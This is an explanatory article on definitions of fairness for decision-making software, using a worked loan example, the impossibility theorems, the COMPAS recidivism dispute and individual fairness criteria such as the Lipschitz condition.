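# Definitions of fairness for decision-making software: individual and group criteria, fair outcomes and fair process

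## What fairness means for software that makes decisions

Software fairness is the study of whether programs that make decisions about people wrongly favour or harm anyone because of race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. Such decision software helps determine who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Some programs derive their rules from records of past cases through machine learning. Others follow rules that a person wrote, such as "turn away every applicant who earns less than a fixed sum".

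*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, traces the study of fairness to the late 1960s, when specialists in psychological measurement began to examine whether educational tests were fair. Researchers in machine learning and software engineering took up the subject around 2008, and a dispute in 2016 made it widely known. The news organisation ProPublica had investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. *Justiça Algorítmica* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2025) reports ProPublica's finding that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool labelled black people high risk twice as often as white people. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool was fair, and much of the dispute was about what each side meant by "fair".

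### A loan program and the words for describing it

A hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, which could be two sexes or two ethnic groups. Group membership is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which a decision should not wrongly depend (some authors say "sensitive attribute"). In group A, 60 applicants have a high income and 40 a low one. In group B, 30 have a high income and 70 a low one. In both groups, 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of low-income applicants would repay a loan. The lender's program receives each applicant's income but not their group. It lends to every high-income applicant and nobody else, so 60 people in A and 30 in B get loans.

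An applicant's true label is whether they would in fact repay. The program has to decide without it and relies on a prediction, here that people with high incomes repay and people with low incomes do not. Researchers write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 for the positive value and 0 for the negative one. For the loan program, "positive" means "will repay", which is also the favourable result for the applicant. But for a tool that predicts reoffending, "positive" means "will reoffend", which is unfavourable to the defendant. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, found that their results for the COMPAS data ran in the opposite direction to those for eight other datasets for this reason.

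A real lender learns the true label only of the people it lends to, because someone who gets no loan can neither repay nor default. It can therefore only estimate how many creditworthy people it turned away, whereas the example stipulates those figures.

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question. In group A, 48 of the high-income applicants and 8 of the low-income ones would repay, a base rate of 56%. In group B, 24 and 14 would repay, a base rate of 38%. The whole gap comes from the mix of incomes, since people with the same income repay at the same rate in both groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 60% in A and 30% in B. US hiring guidelines of 1978 also use the selection rate. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues,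 2025) notes that they ask that no race, sex or ethnic group have a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's.

Leaving the group out of the inputs does not remove all information about it. A proxy is an input that is not protected but carries information about a protected attribute. The usual example is the US ZIP code. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) explains that because some ethnic groups live concentrated in particular areas, a credit decision that uses the code may disadvantage one of them more than others. Income is a proxy in the loan example too. Of the 90 high-income applicants, 60 belong to group A, so anyone who knows an applicant's income can guess the group with better than even odds. But income also predicts repayment, and equally well in both groups. Much of the argument over fairness criteria concerns inputs like this, which carry information about the group and also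 predict the outcome.

Comparing the prediction with the true label gives four possible outcomes for each applicant.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP): gets a loan and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| False positive (FP): gets a loan and would default | 12 | 6 |
| False negative (FN): gets no loan but would repay | 8 | 14 |
| True negative (TN): gets no loan and would default | 32 | 56 |

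Almost every numerical definition of fairness starts from these counts. The rates that matter most are the following, with group A's figures worked out.

| Rate | Formula | In the loan example | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | share of those who would repay who get a loan | 48/56 = 86% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of those who would repay who get none | 8/56 = 14% |
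| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of those who would default who get a loan | 12/44 = 27% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | share of borrowers who repay | 48/60 = 80% |

People easily confuse the true positive rate with the positive predictive value because both have the same numerator, the 48 applicants who got a loan and would repay it. The true positive rate divides that number by everyone who would have repaid, and the positive predictive value divides it by everyone who got a loan. The first matters to a creditworthy applicant who was refused a loan, and the second matters to the lender. Group criteria of fairness require one or more such rates to be equal across groups. For instance, statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

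### Fairness as a quality of software

For some years, making software fair was mostly the work of machine-learning researchers, who looked for ways to train fair models on biased data. Brun and Meliou (2018), in *Software Fairness*, argued that this was too narrow because fairness is a quality of software, as security is. Engineers have learned that they rarely get a secure system by building an insecure one and fixing it afterwards. They have to include security in the requirements, design for it, test and verify it, and maintain it as the code changes. Brun and Meliou wanted engineers to treat fairness the same way, including by writing tests that detect when a later change to the code or data reintroduces discrimination.

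Their argument rests on the claim that incomplete requirements, poor design, programming errors and unintended interactions between components can make a program biased, just as biased data can. Suppose that the loan program involves no biased data, but a simple coding error makes it mistake weekly pay for monthly pay. It will then turn away people with good incomes who are paid weekly, and if more of those people belong to group B, the error falls mainly on group B.

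Brun and Meliou's own cases support the same conclusion. E-Verify is a US government system that employers use to check whether new staff may legally work. Its rejection rates were 30 times higher for naturalised citizens than for people born as citizens, and 50 times higher for legal temporary residents, because errors were more common in one of the two sets of government records it relied on. The fault was in data that the program looked up, and no machine learning was involved. Requirements can also cause unfairness. On one dataset, a machine-learning system met a requirement not to discriminate by sex, but the requirement significantly increased its discrimination by race.

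Later work mostly agrees on the range of causes. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists implementation errors and emergent behaviour alongside learning from data. How much each cause contributes is less clear. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) analysed 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles by practitioners. Unrepresentative or skewed data ranked first among the causes of unfairness in these documents, followed by the design of algorithms and models, with human judgement and gaps in evaluation lower down. This ranking reflects what practitioners write about, which may not match what goes wrong. Chen and colleagues, collecting papers in 2023, found no fairness testing of machine-learning frameworks (the shared libraries on which most models run) or of the parts of a system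 that do no learning, such as data storage and user interfaces. Faults in these areas may be rare, or researchers may not have looked for them.

Specifying what the software should do, which is where Brun and Meliou wanted engineers to begin, has also had little attention. In *Software Fairness*, Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 publications and found that most dealt with testing for bias or reducing it, and few with specification. Nguyen and colleagues describe a fairness requirement as an explicit, verifiable and context-specific statement of how a system should ensure equitable treatment. "The selection rates of groups A and B must differ by no more than ten percentage points" fits this description, but "The program must be fair to both groups" does not. The loan program fails the ten-point requirement.

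In a 2025 study, Valença and de Souza Santos raise a serious objection to this approach: once fairness becomes an attribute of software, engineers see only the harms that fit that format. One of their examples is a ride-hailing app whose suggested routes took drivers and passengers through parts of Rio de Janeiro controlled by drug traffickers. The app made no decision about one person that could be compared with a decision about another, so a fairness metric has nothing to measure. Another example is a service that guesses a person's gender from a first name. Engineers can check whether it guesses equally well for men and women without ever questioning its assumption that there are only two genders. The objection limits the comparison with security but does not overturn it. Tests can still usefully find departures from a written condition, but the choice of condition has to come from elsewhere.

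### Fairness bugs

A software bug is standardly defined as an imperfection in a program that causes a mismatch between existing conditions and those engineers require. Chen and colleagues apply this definition to fairness, defining a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that causes a mismatch between existing and required fairness conditions.

The same program can have a fairness bug or not, depending on what its developers required. If the lender requires equal selection rates, the difference between 60% and 30% is a bug. If the lender requires only that the decision stay the same when only the applicant's group changes, the program has no fairness bug, because it never receives the group. Security also depends partly on the specification, but a leaked password file is a failure under any specification. Brun and Meliou concede that many fairness definitions, each reasonable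 in some context, are impossible to satisfy together, so a change that fixes a bug under one lender's definition may create one under another's.

Some authors use the idea more narrowly. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) treats bias as a software quality defect, because the model struggles to assign favourable labels correctly to unprivileged groups and unfavourable labels correctly to privileged ones. On that account, unfairness is a kind of inaccuracy. This leaves out fairness criteria that even an error-free program can fail. In the loan example, a program that lent to exactly those who would repay would make no errors, but it would lend to 56% of group A and 38% of group B. It would still count as defective under a requirement of equal selection rates.

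Fairness bugs are also harder to catch than ordinary ones. One wrong sum is enough to show that a calculator is broken, but a single loan refusal is not enough to show that a lending program is unfair. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) explains that when individual fairness compares two people with the same relevant qualifications but different protected attributes, no single input can violate it, because the violation lies in the relation between their results. Checking a group condition requires many decisions, and Brun and Meliou add that the result depends on who applies as well as on the code. The same income rule would give equal selection rates in a town where both groups have the same mix of incomes, even with no change to the program.

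### Whom to compare and what to judge

Any fairness condition involves two independent choices, whom to compare and what to judge. The first is between group fairness, which requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal, or nearly so, across groups, and individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar in the relevant respects receive similar treatment. The second is between distributive fairness, which concerns who receives what, and procedural fairness, which concerns how the decision is made. Wang and colleagues formally define all four combinations in their 2024 paper. In a lending program, each might fail as follows.

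| | Comparing individuals | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the outcome | Two applicants have the same income and debts. One gets a loan and the other does not. | 60% of group A get loans, and 30% of group B do. |
| Judging the process | Two similar applicants get no loan, one because of her income and the other because of his postcode. | Across many matched pairs, income settles the decision for applicants in A, and postcode for those in B. |

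The complaint in the bottom row is about the reasons for the decisions. The decisions themselves might be identical, so counting loans would not reveal the problem.

The table does not cover every complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints that compare one person or group with another from complaints that someone was treated worse than she should have been. An applicant rejected because of a wrong entry in her file has a grievance even if the lender makes the same mistake with everyone.

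Many writers conflate the two choices, using "group" to mean "distributive" and "individual" to mean "procedural". The familiar group criteria count decisions, and Hertweck, Heitz and Loi remark that researchers have usually linked them to egalitarianism, a theory of distributive justice. This makes it easy to read the formulas as mathematical statements of distributive ideals. Individual fairness speaks of "treating" people alike, which sounds procedural, although the usual test compares only the results that two people receive. Legal terms add to the confusion. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) equates procedural fairness with the absence of disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) and outcome fairness with the absence of disparate impact (a neutral practice that burdens one group more without adequate justification).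 *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) classifies both legal concepts under distributive fairness.

Whether a criterion concerns individuals or groups does not determine whether it concerns process or outcomes. In the 2025 study, Valença and de Souza Santos compare two criteria that concern individuals. Fairness through unawareness, which forbids using protected attributes to make the decision, is procedural, while fairness through awareness, which requires equal decisions for people who are similar for the task, is distributive. Hinsch defends a group statistic as the only formal test of *procedural* fairness. Under this test, a computational procedure does not discriminate if its predictions are equally reliable in every demographic group. The loan program would pass because in each group 80% of the people who get loans would repay them, and 80% of those who get none would have defaulted. Hinsch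 treats the just distribution of benefits and burdens as a further question that this test does not settle.

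## Group criteria: equal rates, and why they cannot all hold

The loan program passes Hinsch's test of equal reliability, but it fails several other group criteria because each criterion compares a different set of people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sorted most of the criteria into three families, which *The Fairness Field Guide* calls independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Separation compares only people with the same true label, such as those who would repay. Sufficiency compares only people who received the same decision or score, such as those who got loans. In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, and P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that an applicant in group A gets a loan.

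### Independence: equal selection rates

Independence requires the decision to carry no information about the group. For a yes-or-no decision this is statistical parity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Selection rates almost never match exactly, so engineers measure how far apart they are. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, subtract one rate from the other and ask for a result near zero. The loan program's rates of 60% and 30% differ by 30 percentage points. Other authors divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.5 here, and set a minimum such as 0.8, the figure in the US four-fifths rule. The two measures can disagree. Selection rates of 3% and 2% are one percentage point apart, but their ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 minimum. Rates of 90% and 75% are 15 points apart, but their ratio is 0.83,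 which meets it.

Statistical parity ignores the true label, so an error-free lender can fail it and a careless one can pass. *The Fairness Field Guide* reports Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's objection that a decision-maker may select carefully in one group and at random in the other. Suppose the lender keeps its 60 high-income borrowers in group A and picks 60 borrowers from group B at random. The selection rates are now equal, but 48 of the borrowers selected from A would repay, compared with only about 23 of those from B.

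A variant called conditional statistical parity compares selection rates only among people who have the same value of an explanatory feature. Alves, Bernier and colleagues, in *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*, describe such a feature as one that is correlated with the protected attribute but also gives factual information about the label. If the lender treats income as explanatory, the 30-point gap disappears, because in both groups every high-income applicant gets a loan and no low-income applicant does. Whether income should count as an explanation is a moral and legal question that the lender has to answer before comparing the rates.

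### Separation: equal error rates

Separation requires the decision to be independent of the group among people with the same true label. For yes-or-no decisions it is the criterion called equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1 this compares true positive rates, and with y = 0 it compares false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. The loan program fails both criteria. Its true positive rate is 85.7% in A (48 of 56) and 63.2% in B (24 of 38), and its false positive rate is 27.3% in A (12 of 44) and 9.7% in B (6 of 62). A creditworthy applicant is less likely to be approved in B because a larger share of B's creditworthy people have low incomes.

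### Sufficiency: decisions and scores that mean the same in each group

Sufficiency reverses the order of conditioning. It requires the true label to be independent of the group among people who received the same decision. Predictive parity applies this to the favourable decision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity means that groups have equal positive predictive value, also called precision. Full sufficiency also requires the share of defaulters among the people the lender refused to be equal across groups. Hinsch's test combines these two conditions, so the loan program meets both. The formula for predictive parity is easy to confuse with the one for equal opportunity, which has the same symbols in a different order. Benítez-Peña and colleagues label the equal opportunity formula, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G), as predictive parity.

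Many programs first compute a probability, then turn it into a decision. Calibration within groups is the sufficiency criterion for such scores. It requires that, among the people in each group who receive a score of s, a share s have the outcome. If the loan program gave high-income applicants a score of 0.8 and low-income applicants 0.2, it would be calibrated in both groups.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a calibrated score above 0.5, and the approved applicants mostly score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The scores are accurate for both groups, but about 90% of approved applicants repay in the first group and about 60% in the second.

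| Criterion | Family | Group A | Group B | Loan program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (selection rate) | Independence | 60% | 30% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | Separation | 85.7% | 63.2% | Fails |
| Equalized odds (true and false positive rates) | Separation | 85.7%, 27.3% | 63.2%, 9.7% | Fails |
| Predictive parity (precision) | Sufficiency | 80% | 80% | Holds |
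| Calibration within groups (share who repay at scores 0.8 and 0.2) | Sufficiency | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | Holds |

### What it takes to repair the loan program

The lender can reach equal opportunity by lending to more people in group B. It already lends to all of B's high-income applicants, so the extra borrowers must have low incomes, and only one in five of them would repay. Raising B's true positive rate from 63.2% to 85.7% requires about 43 such loans, of which fewer than nine would be repaid. Equal opportunity does not limit B's false positive rate, which rises from 9.7% to about 65% (against 27.3% in A), or its precision, which falls from 80% to about 45%.

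The lender can also satisfy equalized odds if it treats the groups differently. In A it lends to about 48 of the 60 high-income applicants, chosen at random. In B it lends to all 30 high-income applicants and about nine low-income ones. The true positive rate is then about 68% in both groups and the false positive rate about 22%. But the lender refuses some high-income people in A while lending to low-income people in B, which conflicts with treating similar individuals alike. Predictive parity also fails, since 80% of borrowers repay in A and about 66% in B.

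### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

No other repair would have kept all three rates equal. Chouldechova (2017) proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* from a relation among the rates. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN would repay and (1 − p)N would default.

1. The program lends to a share TPR (the true positive rate) of those who would repay, which makes TPR × pN true positives.
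2. If the precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. With a precision of 80%, for example, there is one defaulter for every four borrowers who repay.
3. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group A of the loan example, this is 0.56/0.44 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.857 = 0.273. In group B it is 0.38/0.62 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.632 = 0.097. Both match the rates counted directly.

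If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal for both. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the odds of the outcome in the group, and it differs whenever the base rates differ. The false positive rates must then differ too, so equalized odds fails.

The exception is when precision is 100% in both groups, which makes the middle factor, and therefore the false positive rate, zero. A program can achieve this without predicting perfectly. For example, a very cautious lender might lend only to people who are certain to repay and reach half of the creditworthy people in each group. It would have equal precision and equal error rates despite the unequal base rates. But its refusals would be less reliable in A. In the loan example, 28 of the 72 people it refused in A would have repaid (39%), compared with 19 of 81 in B (23%). If the criteria also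 require refusals to be equally reliable, only a program that makes no errors can meet them all.

According to Chouldechova, a lender that makes some bad loans must accept unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates, or unequal precision. Either of the first two options can make its lending decisions much worse. To keep precision at 80% in both groups and equalize the false positive rates, the lender in the example would have to cut its loans in A from 60 to about 21, lowering A's true positive rate from 86% to 30%.

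### The same conflict for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that output probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, as defined above.
- Balance for the negative class: people who truly lack the outcome have the same average score in each group.
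- Balance for the positive class: people who truly have the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend equalized odds from decisions to scores. Under the theorem, a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction of who has the outcome.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who would default and y that of those who would repay. Then (1 − p)x + py = p. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In the loan example this gives two equations:

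- Group A: 0.44x + 0.56y = 0.56
- Group B: 0.62x + 0.38y = 0.38

The two equations have only one common solution, x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the equations would be identical and have many other solutions. The scores of 0.8 and 0.2 satisfy each equation separately, with x = 0.36 in A and 0.26 in B, and y = 0.71 in A and 0.58 in B, so would-be repayers in B have a lower average score than those in A.

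Since the proof depends only on the scores, it covers human judges as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Small tolerances can still give engineers more options. When Chouldechova let precision differ between two groups of defendants by as little as five percentage points, a wide range of error rates became possible.

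Statistical parity also conflicts with the other families. Calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores. The conflict with equalized odds has one exception. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the decision is unrelated to repayment. A lottery that gave 45 loans to each group would satisfy both criteria, but 56% of its borrowers in A would repay, compared with 38% in B.

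### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS was about this conflict, although neither side framed it that way at first. COMPAS gives a defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that does not ask about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The results for the people they could follow for two years were as follows.

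| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk score (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, low score (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
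| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and the tool's defenders both had their facts right, but they relied on different criteria. ProPublica used error rates, which concern separation. Besides the gap in false positives, it pointed out that white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe analysed the same data and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its defence was predictive parity, a form of sufficiency: a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool, arguing that it was well calibrated.

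The odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. By Chouldechova's equation, the black false positive rate would therefore have been 1.63 times the white rate even if precision and true positive rates had been the same for both groups. The actual ratio was 1.91. The gap was wider because COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72%, against 52% of white reoffenders), although its slightly higher precision for black defendants narrowed the gap a little.

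ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars, working independently, had reached this conclusion. It also described how Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. A higher-risk label would then be stronger evidence of reoffending for a black defendant than for a white one. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat the same label differently by race. Matching the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would instead have raised the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

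Unequal error rates matter most when the label affects how people are treated. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk defendants get a longer sentence and everyone else a shorter one. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average gap in sentence length between black and white defendants is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label added a year, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than such white defendants.

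Critics also disputed ProPublica's method. Some thought a cutoff of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in error rates remained at 7. She also found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 1.72 times as high for black defendants, even after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and severity of charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a data-processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted precision, the statistic Northpointe favoured, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica emphasised.

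Both sides rely on arrest data, which miss the many offenders who are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the recorded base rates are wrong, and so is every other rate calculated from the recorded outcomes. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use those outcomes, but it is hard to see why courts should label the same share of every group high risk.

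### Whether fairness requires these criteria at all

Many scholars have concluded from the impossibility results that any prediction tool must be unfair to somebody. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that this follows only if the criteria are requirements of fairness. He examines eleven criteria, including all those above except conditional statistical parity, and argues that only calibration within groups might be a requirement.

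Hedden argues by counterexample. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. A program has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Hedden supposes that the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, so ten people in each room get heads and the base rates are equal.

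| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of those who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of those who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The program violates statistical parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and both balance conditions. Yet it does not use room membership, relies on the one relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anything could. Hedden concludes that the program is perfectly fair and that the criteria it violates are therefore not necessary for fairness. The gaps arise because most people in room A are clear cases, with coins far from 0.5, while people in room B have coins close to 0.5. Error rates depend heavily on how many clear cases a group contains, which may have nothing to do with how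 the program treats anyone.

Calibration holds because the scores are the true chances. Hedden also argues that if it failed, the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups, so anyone relying on it would have to take the group into account. He does not think calibration is enough, however. In the loan example, suppose the lender still scored group A by income but gave everyone in B 0.38, the group's base rate. The scores would be calibrated in both groups, but if the lender required a score above 0.5, nobody in B would get a loan, including the 24 high-income people who would repay.

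Calibration can also conflict with ignoring the protected attribute. In another of Hedden's cases, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A is known to have a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B a 0.3 chance. A program can be calibrated only if it takes the room into account. Hedden is inclined to say that fairness does not require ignoring group membership here.

His conclusion covers only predictions, and a fair prediction may still feed into an unjust decision. He adds that an unequal error rate may be some evidence that a program relies on group membership or a proxy for it. And if a fair prediction tool harms a disadvantaged group and nobody can prevent the harm in another way, there may be good reason to change or abandon the tool.

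The main reply is that coins are a poor guide to people. Hertweck (2023), writing with Viganò, Heitz and Loi in *People are not coins*, argues that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. Hedden grants that room membership, unlike race, is not a basis of historical oppression and does not influence how people's coins land, but he answers that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. His answer defeats the claim that fairness always requires, say, equal error rates, but not a narrower claim about some kinds of decision.

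Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a principle of this narrower kind. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if, among people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes, the statistical prospects of benefit or harm differ with morally arbitrary traits. If a loan is justified because the applicant would repay it, this principle supports equal true positive rates. If it is justified by the applicant's income, the original loan program satisfies the principle.

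The coin example also assumes that the available information is fixed. In room B, the label is the best information available, so nobody is at fault for the extra errors. A lender, however, chooses what information to collect. If rent records would show which low-income applicants in group B are creditworthy, the lender could make fewer errors in that group by collecting those records, and the applicants it wrongly refuses have a complaint that people in room B don't.

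### What equal averages can hide

A program can also satisfy a group criterion and still treat people unfairly, because opposite biases can cancel out. Brun and Meliou make this point with tall and short applicants. In a version with numbers, each group has 50 tall and 50 short applicants, and half of every category would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tall applicants who get loans | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
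| Short applicants who get loans | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| All applicants who get loans | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The selection rates are equal. If the program picks at random within each category, the true positive rates, false positive rates and precision are also 50% in both groups. But a tall applicant is four times as likely to get a loan in A as in B, and a short applicant is four times as likely to get one in B as in A. Conditional statistical parity would reveal this bias only if an engineer thought to check height. Comparing the program's decisions on the same applicant with only the group changed does not require that guess.

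Summary formulas can also let gaps cancel out. Benítez-Peña and colleagues express equalized odds as the average of two signed gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and ask for a result near zero. If A's true positive rate were 20 points higher than B's and its false positive rate 20 points lower, the average would be zero, even though the program made both kinds of mistake more often for people in B. Averaging the absolute values of the gaps avoids this.

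Cancellation is more serious when the second characteristic is also protected. If the table had men and women in place of tall and short people, the program would pass checks by group and by sex, since both groups and both sexes would have a selection rate of 50%. But women in A and men in B would get loans at a rate of 20%, against 80% for the others. Researchers call this intersectional bias. *The Fairness Field Guide* says that group statistics give a meaningful guarantee only to the "average" member of a marginalised group, and none to its subgroups.

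One remedy is to compare every combination of attributes, but their number grows quickly. Five attributes with three values each produce 243 subgroups. If ProPublica's 7,214 defendants were spread evenly across them, each would contain about 30 people, and chance alone would often move a subgroup's selection rate by nine percentage points or more. Real populations are spread less evenly, so some subgroups would be almost empty.

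Software engineers have begun to build tools to reduce intersectional bias. An earlier method trained several models on altered copies of the data so that together they covered every combination of protected attributes. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Moussa, Hort and Sarro, 2026) instead flips the protected attributes of a random share of the training records and searches for the share and model settings that give the best accuracy and statistical parity. It returns a range of models, so that the people responsible can choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness. The researchers compared it with 26 alternatives on 11 combinations of dataset and protected attributes, using three group criteria and their intersectional versions, and found that it reduced intersectional bias more than the best earlier method. Such a tool can compare only the subgroups recorded in the data.

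## Individual criteria: treating similar people alike

Individual criteria compare the program's decision about one person with its decision about a comparable person, whereas group criteria compare averages. Individual criteria differ in how they define "comparable", and so in how much an engineer has to assume before using them.

### Leaving the protected attribute out

Fairness through unawareness assumes the least of the individual criteria. It only forbids using protected attributes in the decision, so two applicants whose other inputs are identical always get the same decision. The loan program meets this criterion because it receives only income. Engineers can often meet it by deleting a column of data.

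Deleting a protected attribute does not prevent discrimination when other data act as proxies for it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this approach "fairness through blindness" and argue that the remaining data often also encode the deleted attribute. They cite an informal study in which researchers predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends. Deleting his own stated preference would not have hidden it. Redlining, the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are mostly poor or people of colour, requires only an address.

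Leaving the attribute out can even create unfairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine an insurer that knows which drivers own red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 2 but only the first is in the group, the first scores 3 and the second scores 2. An insurer that sees only these scores charges the first driver more for the same risk. If it also knows who is in the group, it can subtract the 1 and charge both the same.

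### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues therefore let a program use any information, including the protected attribute, but require it to treat similar people similarly. Their condition applies to every pair of people x and y:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, which measures how different they are for the task at hand. Mx is the program's treatment of x, expressed as a probability for each possible outcome, and D is the distance between the two treatments. Mathematicians call a function whose changes are limited in this way a Lipschitz function. Later authors often write the limit as L × d(x, y), as *FairExpand* (2025) does, where a larger constant L permits larger differences in treatment. Dwork and colleagues include the choice of L in d.

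For D, the distance between two people's treatments, they first suggest the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher 2021) gives an example with two college applicants from the same school who have similar grades and test scores. One has a less wealthy family, but the similarity measure ignores wealth and puts the applicants 0.01 apart. The program gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The distance between their treatments is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2, twenty times the limit of 0.01. If the first applicant has a 0.9 chance, the second must have at least 0.89.

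Dwork and colleagues also offer a second version of D, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome. In Fleisher's example, the largest ratio is for rejection, which is three times as likely for one applicant as for the other, so D is about 1.1. This version is stricter about rare outcomes, where a small difference in probability can be a large relative difference in risk.

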